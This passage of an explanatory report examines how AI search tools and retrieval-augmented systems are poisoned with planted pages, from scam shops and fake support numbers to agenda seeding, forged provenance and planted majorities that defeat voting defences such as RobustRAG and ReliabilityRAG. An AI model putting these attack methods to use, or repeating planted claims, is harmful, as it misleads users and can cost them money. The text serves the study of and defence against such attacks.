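Scammers filled search results with fake shops and phone numbers long before AI search existed. Such a page in an AI answer may be ordinary search spam that the tool failed to filter out, or someone may have designed it for AI tools to find. Users can lose money in either case, but only the second is clearly an attack on the AI system.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Risky sites, including impostors of real retailers and sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without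 comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worst, which would fit the pattern for thinly covered subjects. The test does not show whether anyone built these sites with AI in mind.

A case involving the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley is similarly uncertain. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, scammers copied the brand's website after it stopped operating as an independent retailer, and the copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. TechSpot reports that the fake shops took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. The researchers only suspect deliberate poisoning. Closing a genuine site can by itself create a data void, in which copies no longer have to compete with the original.

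The evidence that content was planted is stronger for fake support numbers. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* examines a campaign that targeted people looking for a number to report fraud. Fake contacts appeared in searches about Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. In one case, a search engine's AI summary drew on the scammers' PDFs and listed their number as a key contact next to genuine advice. The scammers clearly planted the PDFs, though perhaps to influence ordinary search results as much as the AI summary.

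The security company Aurascape describes a campaign more plainly designed for AI. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, scammers placed fake airline support numbers on hacked government and university sites, in Yelp reviews and in YouTube descriptions. They wrote the material as short questions and answers, which are easy for a language model to quote. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected tools. Spreading one number over several trusted sites could also manufacture consensus. In some of Aurascape's tests, the AI system drew on spam even when it gave the correct contact details.

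None of these reports shows how many people lost money. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a malicious-link rate of 1.7% across 2,905 responses from four AI tools asked about the login pages of large banks and retailers. That rate is low for a single query but a serious problem for a service with millions of users. Graphika, Aurascape and Netcraft all sell protection or intelligence services, so they have an interest in publicising such threats.

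### What researchers have demonstrated on commercial products

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies from a literature search that ran to September 2026. None tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. Nineteen used simulated or offline collections, four inserted material into real search results, and 11 used the live web. Nine of the 34 dealt with deep-research systems. Four of those nine ran on the live web, but they studied other problems, such as harmful requests and made-up references.

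The 34 do not include the October experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Guerra and colleagues. Both teams got planted claims from public pages into answers from ordinary AI search, not from deep-research products. Neither team tried to overturn a well-documented fact. Luo and colleagues also list an earlier live attack in which Nestaas and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and changed what AI search systems recommended.

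An agent that keeps searching may find genuine pages that outweigh a single planted one, provided it doesn't stop at the first plausible result. But repeated searching could also expose it to more planted evidence. In Breadcrumbing, a study described by Luo and colleagues, the attacker added one coordinated entry to the results of every search. This requires control over part of the results list, for instance through a malicious search tool, which someone who only publishes pages doesn't have. In another study, HAE-GEO, ten search agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported each other. Telling the agents to verify claims made them check more, but they rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted.

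An agent's early reading also shapes its later searches, which an attacker can exploit. Luo and colleagues tested this with an attack they call agenda seeding, in which planted pages introduce an invented measure for comparing products. An agent that adopts the measure may then search for scores that only the attacker has published. In 3,520 runs on an offline collection, the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16–28% of reports, while planted instructions and ordinary promotional text had almost no effect for the same effort. Detectors for planted instructions failed because the pages contained none. Telling the agent to verify its evidence reduced the attack's success but made the reports noticeably less useful.

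## Why text alone cannot show that sources are independent

Scammers spread one fake airline phone number across several trusted sites, giving AI search tools what looked like several agreeing sources. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that reading such pages more carefully cannot, in general, show whether they are independent, because independent pages could contain exactly the same text. Differences between reports also prove little. In Bara's opening example, three analysts give different, detailed arguments that a firm will default, but all rely on the same credit-rating report.

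### When another report adds nothing

An evidence root, in Bara's terms, is the original evidence from which one or more reports descend. The registration papers are the root of the archive's page about Tarnwick Instruments, and also of any blog post that takes its date from that page. Bara calls a further report an epistemic Sybil when it adds nothing to what the system already has:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

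Here Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of reports already accepted, and Z is the new report. I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, someone who already knows R learns nothing more about Θ from Z.

Whether a source is an epistemic Sybil does not depend on its wording, author or intent. A new author's paraphrase is one if it only reworks a report the system already has, and so is an honest reprint of a wire story. The varied passages in Lee and Kim's Sybil benchmark are hostile examples. The definition does depend on what the system has already read, so a blog post that adds nothing for a system that has read the archive's page could be valuable to one that hasn't.

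A related result limits what any number of retellings can achieve. If people or models produced a set of reports Y from evidence E and nothing else, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

A thousand summaries and translations of the registration papers can't contain more information about the founding date than the papers do.

Philosophers had worked on the same problem with human witnesses. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much a layperson should be swayed by the number of experts on one side, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru, Y a follower and H the claim, Y's agreement adds nothing when

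P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) = P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's beliefs still adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true and false beliefs. A follower adds evidence by examining the guru's reasons and sometimes catching a mistake.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general, and that this matters for how people should treat rumours. Even on Goldman's own condition, a repeated rumour is some evidence if people pass on true rumours more readily than false ones. Planted pages are not filtered this way, because the attacker repeats the claim whether or not it is true.

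### One pair of reports, two correct answers

Bara's main theorem needs only two reports. Suppose the question is whether Tarnwick was founded before 1980, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Two pages say yes, and each is right with probability p.

If one page copied the other, the second page changes nothing, and the probability that the answer is yes is p. If the writers worked independently, they are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Since the pages agree, those are the only two possibilities left, and the probability of yes is

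p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.7, the copied pair warrants a probability of 0.70 and the independent pair warrants 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The two pairs of pages can be identical word for word, so a rule based only on the text must give both the same number. The midpoint, about 0.772, minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by about 0.072 for either pair. Bara assumes the rule is given p, which a real system would have to guess. Picking the number at random can't bring the average error below about 0.072 for both pairs.

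The gap widens as pages are added. By the same calculation, five agreeing pages warrant a confidence of 0.70 if four are copies of the fifth, and about 0.986 if all five are independent. A system that reports the same confidence in both cases must be off by at least 0.14 in one of them.

A system could instead estimate how common copying is. If half of all such pairs are copies, the correct figure for an agreeing pair is about 0.75. This is below the halfway point because copies always agree and independent reports sometimes don't, which makes agreement a mild sign of copying. Over many ordinary questions, 0.75 would be right on average. But an attacker chooses which questions to plant pages on, and the system can infer little about those questions from the usual rate of copying.

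*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that screen items for a human expert. Agents built on similar models may perceive an item the same way and so make the same mistake. Without an assumption about how the agents err, their outputs cannot show whether a consensus is right, however many agents there are. In the paper's worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. The nominations alone are equally consistent with human experts accepting all 200, 120 or none, so finding out which is true requires asking the experts.

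### What many readings of one source are worth

Even if copies add nothing, counting each evidence root only once goes too far, because one report may convey only part of what its source contains and may include mistakes that another reader of the source would not make.

Suppose the only record of Tarnwick's founding is an old ledger. The date in it is typically off by two years, and the handwriting is so bad that each reader typically misreads it by a further year. Averaging several readings reduces the reading errors but does nothing about the ledger's own error. In Bara's model, the variance (the average squared error) of the mean of m readings is

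σ² + ν²/m

where σ² is the variance of the source's error and ν² is that of one reader's error. With σ = 2 and ν = 1, one reading has a variance of 5, six readings have 4.17, and no number of readings gets below 4. Six separate ledgers with one reader each would bring it down to 0.83.

The same result can be expressed as an effective number of reports, meaning how many independent reports would be equally informative:

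m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two reports, which in this model equals σ² / (σ² + ν²). For the ledger, ρ = 4/5 = 0.8, so six readings are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 0.8 × 5) = 1.2 independent reports.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Worth of six reports | Worth of unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
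| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large and are equally correlated. It also requires a value for ρ, which the pages do not provide.

The idea is much older than AI search. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model for merging expert forecasts that may be dependent, and found that the merged forecast was quite sensitive to that dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated limits on how much dependent sources can add and found that these limits "tend to be remarkably low". Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the effective-number formula to Clemen and Winkler and point out that telling a model to count each source once can discard real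 evidence.

A similar limit applies to juries. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually see the same evidence, which can mislead all of them, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. In their model, a larger jury interprets the evidence better but can't improve it, so the jury's chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even a very large jury will be right in at most nine cases out of ten. For the same reason, five AI agents that all read the same planted posts can't correct the error by voting.

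### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model had to work out a company's total revenue from a short memo. The companies were fictional, so it could not know the answer from its training. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The memo's total was an imperfect guide to the company's true revenue, just as the ledger was to the founding date.

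A simple statistical method then combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, the interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 reports from the same memo, that share fell to 26.3%, because the interval shrank as if the reports came from 32 separate memos while the estimate hardly improved. A method that allowed for the shared memo kept that share between 85% and 94%.

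Bara fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos to check that the number of reports was not the problem. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the simple method's intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the method that tracked memos. When each report had its own memo, both methods reached 92.7%.

The method that tracked memos still fell short of 95% coverage because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Averaging 32 readings cut the error variance by only 18%, compared with about 65% if the errors had been independent. After Bara allowed for this correlation, coverage returned to 94–95%. Bara decided to try this correction after seeing the shortfall, but estimated the size of the correction from 100 other companies.

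Correlated mistakes lower this limit further. If everyone who read Tarnwick's ledger shared the model's habits to this degree, unlimited readings would count as about 1.06 independent reports instead of 1.25. This matters even without an attacker, because many agents in one system often run on the same model.

The fall to 26.3% shows what happens when software counts every report as independent, not how a language model would react to 32 agreeing pages in its prompt. The studies of repetition described earlier found that some models give exact copies much less weight than the software did, while others accept a claim after a single report. The experiment also used only synthetic memos, one model, and one kind of arithmetic task.

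### A filter that followed the wording

Bara also tested an embedding filter, which groups reports whose explanations have similar vectors and counts each group as one source. For each of 200 companies, the filter received four reports under each of four conditions, which varied whether the reports came from one memo or four and whether their explanations used similar wording.

Switching from similar to dissimilar wording raised the number of sources the filter found by 1.43 on average, while switching from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the threshold Bara had chosen beforehand, the filter wrongly merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and wrongly separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. Bara then tried every threshold that would have changed the grouping, and at each one, at least one of the two error rates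 was 85% or higher.

The mistakes also affected the final estimates. When four reports came from one memo, changing only the wording of their explanations lowered the coverage of the filter's intervals by 12.5 percentage points.

Software wrote the explanations in this test from fixed templates without using the reports, so the text contained no trace of which memo a report came from. A filter that reads only the text could hardly have detected it. Bara describes the design as a deliberately artificial stress test and does not claim that ordinary reports behave this way. It is still a fair model of an attack, because an attacker can choose the wording of every planted page.

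### When the text does give copying away

Bara's theorem rules out a method that always works, but real copies often leave useful clues. Metales and colleagues measured how well various text comparisons separate dependent news articles from independent reports of the same event. The table gives the chance that a comparison rates a dependent pair as more alike than an independent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the dependent articles were rewrites by a language model, and the others were by journalists who had worked from the same agency story, press release or interview.

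| What the method compares | Rewrites by a language model | Journalists using the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | 0.98–0.99 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Runs of five words | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Vocabulary, with rarer words counting more | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Meaning, by embedding models and rerankers | 0.66–0.97 | 0.61–0.76 |

Long runs of shared words were much better than names and numbers for identifying the journalists' articles, because some of those articles kept whole passages from the source. But a measure that ranks texts well doesn't always provide a usable cut-off. At a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing five-word runs caught only 6% of the machine rewrites.

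Comparing the meanings of two texts is a poor test of independence because independent reports of one event should mean much the same thing. On a small set of 11 hand-checked pairs, typical similarity between independent reports was 0.84–0.94, depending on the model, compared with 0.89–0.98 between an article and its rewrite. The ranges overlap because the models give high similarity scores to texts that agree on the facts, whether or not one was copied from the other.

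Mistakes are a better clue. Teachers suspect copying when two pupils make the same odd error, and Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned that intuition into a method for databases. Suppose each source is wrong about 20% of its entries, each entry has 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. The probability that two sources give the same wrong value is then

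- 0.2² / 100 = 0.0004 if they are independent
- 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.16 if one copies the other

One shared mistake multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by about 400. A shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.2, because independent sources often agree on the truth. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

The method relies on identifying which values are wrong, so it alternates between estimating the true values and estimating which sources copied from which. Dong and colleagues tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked 100 of the books by hand, and choosing the most common list was right for 71 of them. Detecting copiers raised that to 83, and the full method, which also uses each shop's accuracy and the similarity between lists, raised it to 89.

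This doesn't contradict the theorem, since Dong and colleagues compare sources over many entries, not just one pair of reports. They assume that independent sources seldom make the same mistake. That assumption is weaker for a popular misconception or an outdated fact, which many people may repeat without copying each other. The comparison also needs enough overlap, and fewer than 1% of bookshop pairs had even ten books in common. Five new websites with one page each about Tarnwick have no record of shared mistakes to examine.

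A patient attacker can also disguise the copying among false sources. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 false sources that copied each other completely could not overturn a single true value. When the false sources copied only half of their entries and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to overturn one. Overturning many values at once was harder for some kinds of attacker, but changing Tarnwick's founding year requires overturning only one.

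### What a record of origins cannot prove

If the text can't settle where reports came from, a system needs other information, such as a record of what each document was derived from, called its provenance. Bara represents provenance as a graph with an arrow from each item to whatever people or software made from it. When the graph shows that a page was made only from documents the system already has, the system can safely give that page no extra weight.

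Showing that two pages are independent is much harder than showing that they are connected. A record lists only known connections, so two pages with different recorded origins may still share an unrecorded cause. One history of Tarnwick might cite a trade directory for a date and another might cite a newspaper, even though both publications took the date from the same mistaken speech by the founder. Separate datasets can likewise sample the same population, and separate instruments can suffer from the same interference.

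Language models are a hidden common source. A model asked only to paraphrase a page may correct or add to it using what it learned in training, and a list of the paraphrase's source documents would not show this. These changes can help if what the model learned is correct, but they can also introduce the same error into two pages that cite entirely different documents.

Even a complete graph wouldn't determine how much weight two related pages deserve, because that depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. This correlation is easy to misjudge. In Bara's results, the method that had exact information about which reports shared a memo was still overconfident until Bara measured how often the model repeated its mistakes.

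All of this assumes an honest record, but a system that gives independent sources more weight also gives people a reason to hide what they copied. Bara leaves open how to design a system in which nobody gains by lying about origins. Honest people may also have reasons for secrecy. For example, a journalist might need to show that two reports came from different informants without naming either, and Bara suggests cryptography could make this possible.

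An authentic record can still be false. A digital signature can establish who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since, but the issuer may have been mistaken or lying. An attacker can also forge the roots. Instead of writing five pages that trace back to one invented source, the Tarnwick attacker could invent a registry extract, a bank letter, a lease, a founder's diary and an old advertisement, each with its own tidy record. The system would then count five roots, although one attacker made them all. According to Bara, something outside the record has to limit who can create a root, such as an institution that vouches for it, a check on the creator's identity, trusted hardware or a real cost.

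## Defences that take a majority among retrieved documents

If neither the text nor a record of origins can prove that sources are independent, a system can assume a limit on how many of the retrieved documents an attacker controls. The usual limit is the honest-majority assumption, that planted documents are fewer than genuine ones. The system then accepts the answer that the larger group of documents supports. It doesn't have to detect which pages copied each other, but it will count five honest reprints of one mistake as five votes.

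### One document, one vote

A planted page can change how the generator reads the other documents in its prompt, for example by calling them outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this with a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted page that dismisses the archive's history of Tarnwick Instruments therefore cannot affect the answer the model draws from the archive's page.

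The simplest way to combine the answers is to vote. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and an attacker can replace any k′ of the documents. At worst, every replaced document had supported the leader and now supports the runner-up. The leader still wins if

a − k′ > b + k′, which is the same as a − b > 2k′

With votes of 7 to 1, the lead is 6. Two replacements can change the vote to 5 to 3, so the leader still wins, but three can produce a 4–4 tie.

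An attacker who can only add documents is weaker than one who can replace them, because each added document pushes out the lowest-ranked one instead of one the attacker chooses. If ten documents voted 7 to 1 and the two lowest-ranked gave no answer, two planted pages would make the vote 7 to 3. To defend against this attacker, Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the documents that would remain and require a lead of more than k′, the number of planted documents.

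### RobustRAG and its certificate

Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text can express one answer in many ways. RobustRAG's keyword method therefore extracts the distinct keywords from the answer the model gives for each document, ignoring replies of "I don't know". It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, then asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. Repeating a word in one document doesn't help the attacker, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

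The minimum count for short questions is the smaller of 3 and one fifth of the number of answers. If all ten documents give an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of them. Two planted pages that agree would get 1974 into the final prompt, and because that prompt lists the keywords alphabetically, it would not show that eight pages had given 1987. A higher minimum would block this but also remove more genuine keywords. If only the archive's page and one planted page give a date, as might happen in the Tarnwick case, the minimum is 0.4 and both years reach the final prompt.

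In the decoding method, the model produces a separate set of probabilities from each document for each token it writes, and the system adds them up. If the top token leads by more than a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have written without any documents. One planted document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so it cannot overturn a lead of 4.

These limits make it possible to prove how the system will behave under any attack of a given size. Xiang and colleagues call such a proof a certificate. It gives a score τ such that

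M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every answer r′ that the system could produce with up to k′ planted documents. Here a is the reference answer, and M is 1 if r′ contains it and 0 if not. A certificate of 1 means that no planted text, however clever, can make the system get that question wrong.

With Mistral-7B, ten documents from Google and one planted document, the keyword method had a certificate of 1 for 38% of 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set based on news stories. Under an actual PoisonedRAG attack, it answered 72% correctly. Some of the questions it answered correctly without a certificate of 1 may be vulnerable to a better attack, while others may be safe even though this cannot be proved with the method. The certified share fell as the number of planted documents rose, reaching zero at five out of ten.

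A system cannot calculate a certificate for a live answer, because the calculation requires the reference answer and a set of documents known to be genuine. The certificate also takes k′ as given and is not an estimate of how many planted documents the retriever will return.

### Keeping the largest consistent group

Reducing documents to keywords discards most of their content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers generated from each document separately only to choose documents, then gives the chosen documents to the generator in full. A small model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers, and the system keeps the largest group of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several groups tie, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents, comparing the best-ranked document in each group first.

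Suppose a newspaper had also dated Tarnwick to 1987, and a trade directory said only that the firm was founded after the Second World War. With two planted pages, the search might return these five documents:

| Rank | Document | Answer | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive's history | 1987 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Planted page | 1974 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | Planted page | 1974 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 | Newspaper | 1987 | 2 and 3 |
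| 5 | Trade directory | After the Second World War | None |

The largest consistent groups are {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. The system keeps the first group because it contains the top-ranked document, and answers 1987. If a planted page had ranked first, the system would have kept the planted group.

Genuine documents were in the majority here, yet the method still had to use rank to break a tie. Shen and colleagues prove that the method keeps exactly the genuine documents if they are the majority, the contradiction detector is perfect, and every planted answer contradicts every genuine one. The directory's vague answer contradicts neither date, so the last condition fails here. A second proof allows for some detector errors but requires a large number of documents, with at most one in five planted. In simulations with ten documents and an imperfect detector, a planted document rarely entered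 the largest group until about three were planted.

Shen and colleagues also tried to fool the detector with documents that told the model to answer "A or B", where A was the true answer and B the false one. In a version of the method for 50 documents, this raised the share of questions for which the system kept a top-ranked planted document from 61% to 72%. Accuracy did not fall, because the generator usually chose A when it read the documents together. Shen and colleagues did not test a document that gives the true answer when read alone and a false one when read with others. That possibility is more worrying because the final step puts the chosen documents back into one prompt, which removes the protection of isolation.

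### Looking for the centre of the evidence

Two newer defences look for a majority among vectors instead of written answers. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate embedding model to measure how each document changes the model's internal representation of the question. They subtract the average change, which mostly reflects the shared subject, and find the geometric median of what remains. This is the point c with the smallest total distance to all the vectors zᵢ:

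c = argminₓ Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

Outliers affect a median much less than an average. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 but the median is 3. RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from a median-based centre and from its nearest neighbours. It then gives the generator the best-scoring documents, up to half of the total.

Quan and colleagues prove that no planted document gets through if fewer than half the documents are planted, the genuine ones cluster together, every planted one lies some distance from every genuine one, and the gap between the two groups is large enough. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which holds whatever the attacker writes, because an attacker may word a planted document so that it lies close to a genuine one. The embedding model also cannot determine when Tarnwick was founded. It can detect only that one document differs from the rest,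 so if most documents give 1974, the archive's page is the outlier.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of documents. For example, eight documents form 56 possible groups of three. The system turns each group into a vector and finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. It then averages the vectors of the documents in the central group, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the generator.

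The method requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted documents:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K, and ε is the number of planted ones. With one planted document among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, which is less than half. At this setting the guarantee therefore covers one planted document in eight, whereas an honest majority of the documents would allow three.

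The certificate also limits only the angle by which planted documents can turn the selected vector, which is less useful than a limit on how they can change the answer. For PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions, the maximum angle averaged about 70 degrees with Mistral-7B and 100 degrees with Vicuna-7B. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the certificate allows the evidence to change almost completely. Tan and colleagues say they do not assume that planted and genuine texts are strictly separable, but in an appendix they make a similar assumption to show that the chosen group is clean.

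PRA-RAG's results are better than its guarantee. In a test with four planted documents among 20, only 28% of the groups of five contained no planted documents, yet attacks succeeded on at most 2% of questions.

### Accuracy and cost

The table gives each paper's own results for Mistral-7B when one of the eight or ten retrieved documents was planted using PoisonedRAG or a similar method. Each pair of figures gives the undefended system first, then the defended one. Only the defended time is available for PRA-RAG.

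| Defence | Question set | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Attack success | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword | RealtimeQA | 69% → 71% | 16% → 72% | 80% → 15% | 0.5 → 1.7 |
| ReliabilityRAG | RealtimeQA | 64% → 70% | 43% → 70% | Not reported | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| RAGSentinel | Natural Questions | 71% → 69% | 53% → 63% | 40% → 4% | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| PRA-RAG | Natural Questions | 61% → 60% | 26% → 62% | 46% → 1% | 6.0 |

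The defences seem to reduce accuracy only slightly here, but they reduce it more in other settings. RobustRAG has difficulty with questions that combine facts from several pages, because the answer may not be in any single document. When Quan and colleagues ran it on HotpotQA without an attack, accuracy fell from 73% to 57% with Mistral-7B and from 76% to 55% with Llama-3.1-8B. With RAGSentinel, Llama's accuracy fell almost as much, to 61%, and it fell from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO.

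These defences can also make long answers worse. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short biographies without an attack, and a judge model scored them out of 100. The average score was 81 with no defence, 61 with RobustRAG's keyword method and 80 with ReliabilityRAG.

A defence can also have a low attack success rate but poor accuracy. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded on 3% of questions against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG. But under attack, PRA-RAG answered only 37% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. On most questions, PRA-RAG gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

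Timings depend heavily on the software and hardware. RobustRAG took under two seconds per question in its own paper, about three in Quan and colleagues' tests and 27 in Tan and colleagues'. PRA-RAG's apparent speed advantage may therefore not hold elsewhere. PRA-RAG also slows down quickly as documents are added, from 6 seconds with eight documents to 68 with 16. Sampling 200 groups instead of checking them all cut the 16-document time to 11 seconds.

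Qian tested plain voting against a stronger attack, with one planted document per question. Answering from each document separately and voting reduced the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 57.5% to 38.2% with five documents and 31.4% with ten. Adding a reranker and a second retrieval method reduced it to 21.3%, but made the system 11 times slower. One planted document in ten should rarely win the vote if the other nine lead to the right answer, so many of them probably led to no usable answer.

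### When the planted documents outnumber the rest

Lee and Kim used a mix of ten passages in which the false answer would win a vote 6 to 2 if the model read each passage as intended. ReliabilityRAG would keep the six planted passages as the largest consistent group, and RAGSentinel would probably place its centre among them.

Voting could make the attack more effective. Lee and Kim did not test voting, but the ordinary models they tested gave the attacker's answer less than a quarter of the time. A majority rule applied to the same evidence would return the attacker's answer.

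An attacker who controls a small part of the collection can still control most of the retrieved documents. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question for a system that read five. On Natural Questions, at least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%. The researchers added the passages directly to a list of 50 candidates, so the passages didn't have to get through the first stage of retrieval.

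In the cases where at least one planted passage got through, attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence and 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. The two defences also reduced accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%. This doesn't refute their guarantees, which do not cover a planted majority. Their success rates under attack were as follows:

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success with either defence |
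|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

The attack already succeeded about half the time with two planted passages, when genuine ones were still the majority. Genuine documents that don't answer the question contribute no votes, so the ones that do answer it have to outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues state this stricter condition themselves.

It often fails in practice. Shen and colleagues found the true answer word for word in an average of 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA questions, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. At 31%, about three of ten retrieved documents contain the answer, so three planted pages that agree with each other could tie with them. For Tarnwick, one planted page ties with the archive's page and two outvote it.

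For their own tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced every document that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. With four of ten documents planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. The replacements isolate the effect of the attack, but they also give the true answer far more votes than an ordinary search would.

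Retrieving more documents helps if the extra ones contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues saw less improvement beyond ten documents, because lower-ranked documents add less relevant information. Searching again with the same question can return more copies of the planted claim. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) addresses this by searching for independent evidence.

### What rank and reputation add

Shen and colleagues argue that search rank is a useful sign of reliability because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Their version for 50 documents relies on rank more heavily than the tie-break does. It draws 20 samples of two documents, generates an answer from each and applies the contradiction graph to those answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it, so the top document has about a 10% chance on each draw and the fiftieth about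 0.06%.

When the defence placed more trust in highly ranked documents, planted instructions succeeded against Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA about 22% of the time if the planted document ranked first and 1% if it ranked last. With the planted document ranked first, this defence was easier to attack than RobustRAG, which ignores rank, so trusting highly ranked documents helps only if the attacker can't get a document to the top.

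The experiment doesn't show how hard that is, because the researchers chose the planted document's position. They also reordered Google's results with a reranker, so the ranks measured relevance more than reputation. In a private collection searched by vectors, rank measures only closeness to the question, so a tie-break by rank would favour the planted Tarnwick pages.

Web search rank is harder to raise, but attackers can add text to pages that already rank well by commenting on a popular thread or hacking a university's website. Xiang and colleagues leave rank and timestamps out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate both.

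A system can instead give each source its own weight. Tran and colleagues describe one method, RAGRank, that adds signals of a source's authority to the retrieval score. Shen and colleagues suggest using citation counts for academic papers, and the author's seniority or the date of the last update for company files. Weights could preserve the correct Tarnwick answer where counting fails. If the archive has a weight of 0.5 and four new websites have 0.1 each, the archive's answer of 1987 wins by 0.5 to 0.4.

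The attacker could reverse that result by getting one of the four pages onto a site with a weight of 0.3, which would give 1974 a total of 0.6. Some signals are much easier to fake than others. Anyone who can edit a file can change its last-updated date, and a group of planted pages can cite each other, but posing as a senior employee requires access to that person's account. Giving a whole site one weight is especially risky if outsiders can post there, because a stranger's comment would count as much as the site's own articles.

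## Defences that detect and remove planted documents

Many detectors of planted text treat agreement among documents as suspicious, although a majority vote would count it in the documents' favour. If five pages about Tarnwick Instruments all give 1974 in a similar way, a detector may flag them as one attacker's work and delete them. This approach can work even when most of the pages are planted, but only if the planted pages differ measurably from genuine ones.

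Some detectors flag individual documents for the system to delete, and others flag the whole search, in which case the system can abstain. The detection rate is the share of planted documents or poisoned searches that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine documents or unpoisoned searches that it flags.

| Signal | What the detector reads | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
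| Documents that are unusually alike | The documents' vectors | A group of documents |
| Conflicts in meaning | The documents, some verified examples and the model's own knowledge | Single documents |
| An answer that changes when a document is missing | The generator's answers with and without each document | One document |
| Attention fixed on few documents | The generator's internal weights on its input | The whole search |
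| Influential words that recur | The generator's internal calculations | The whole search |
| Uneven retrieval scores | The retriever's scores | The whole search |

### Groups that are too alike

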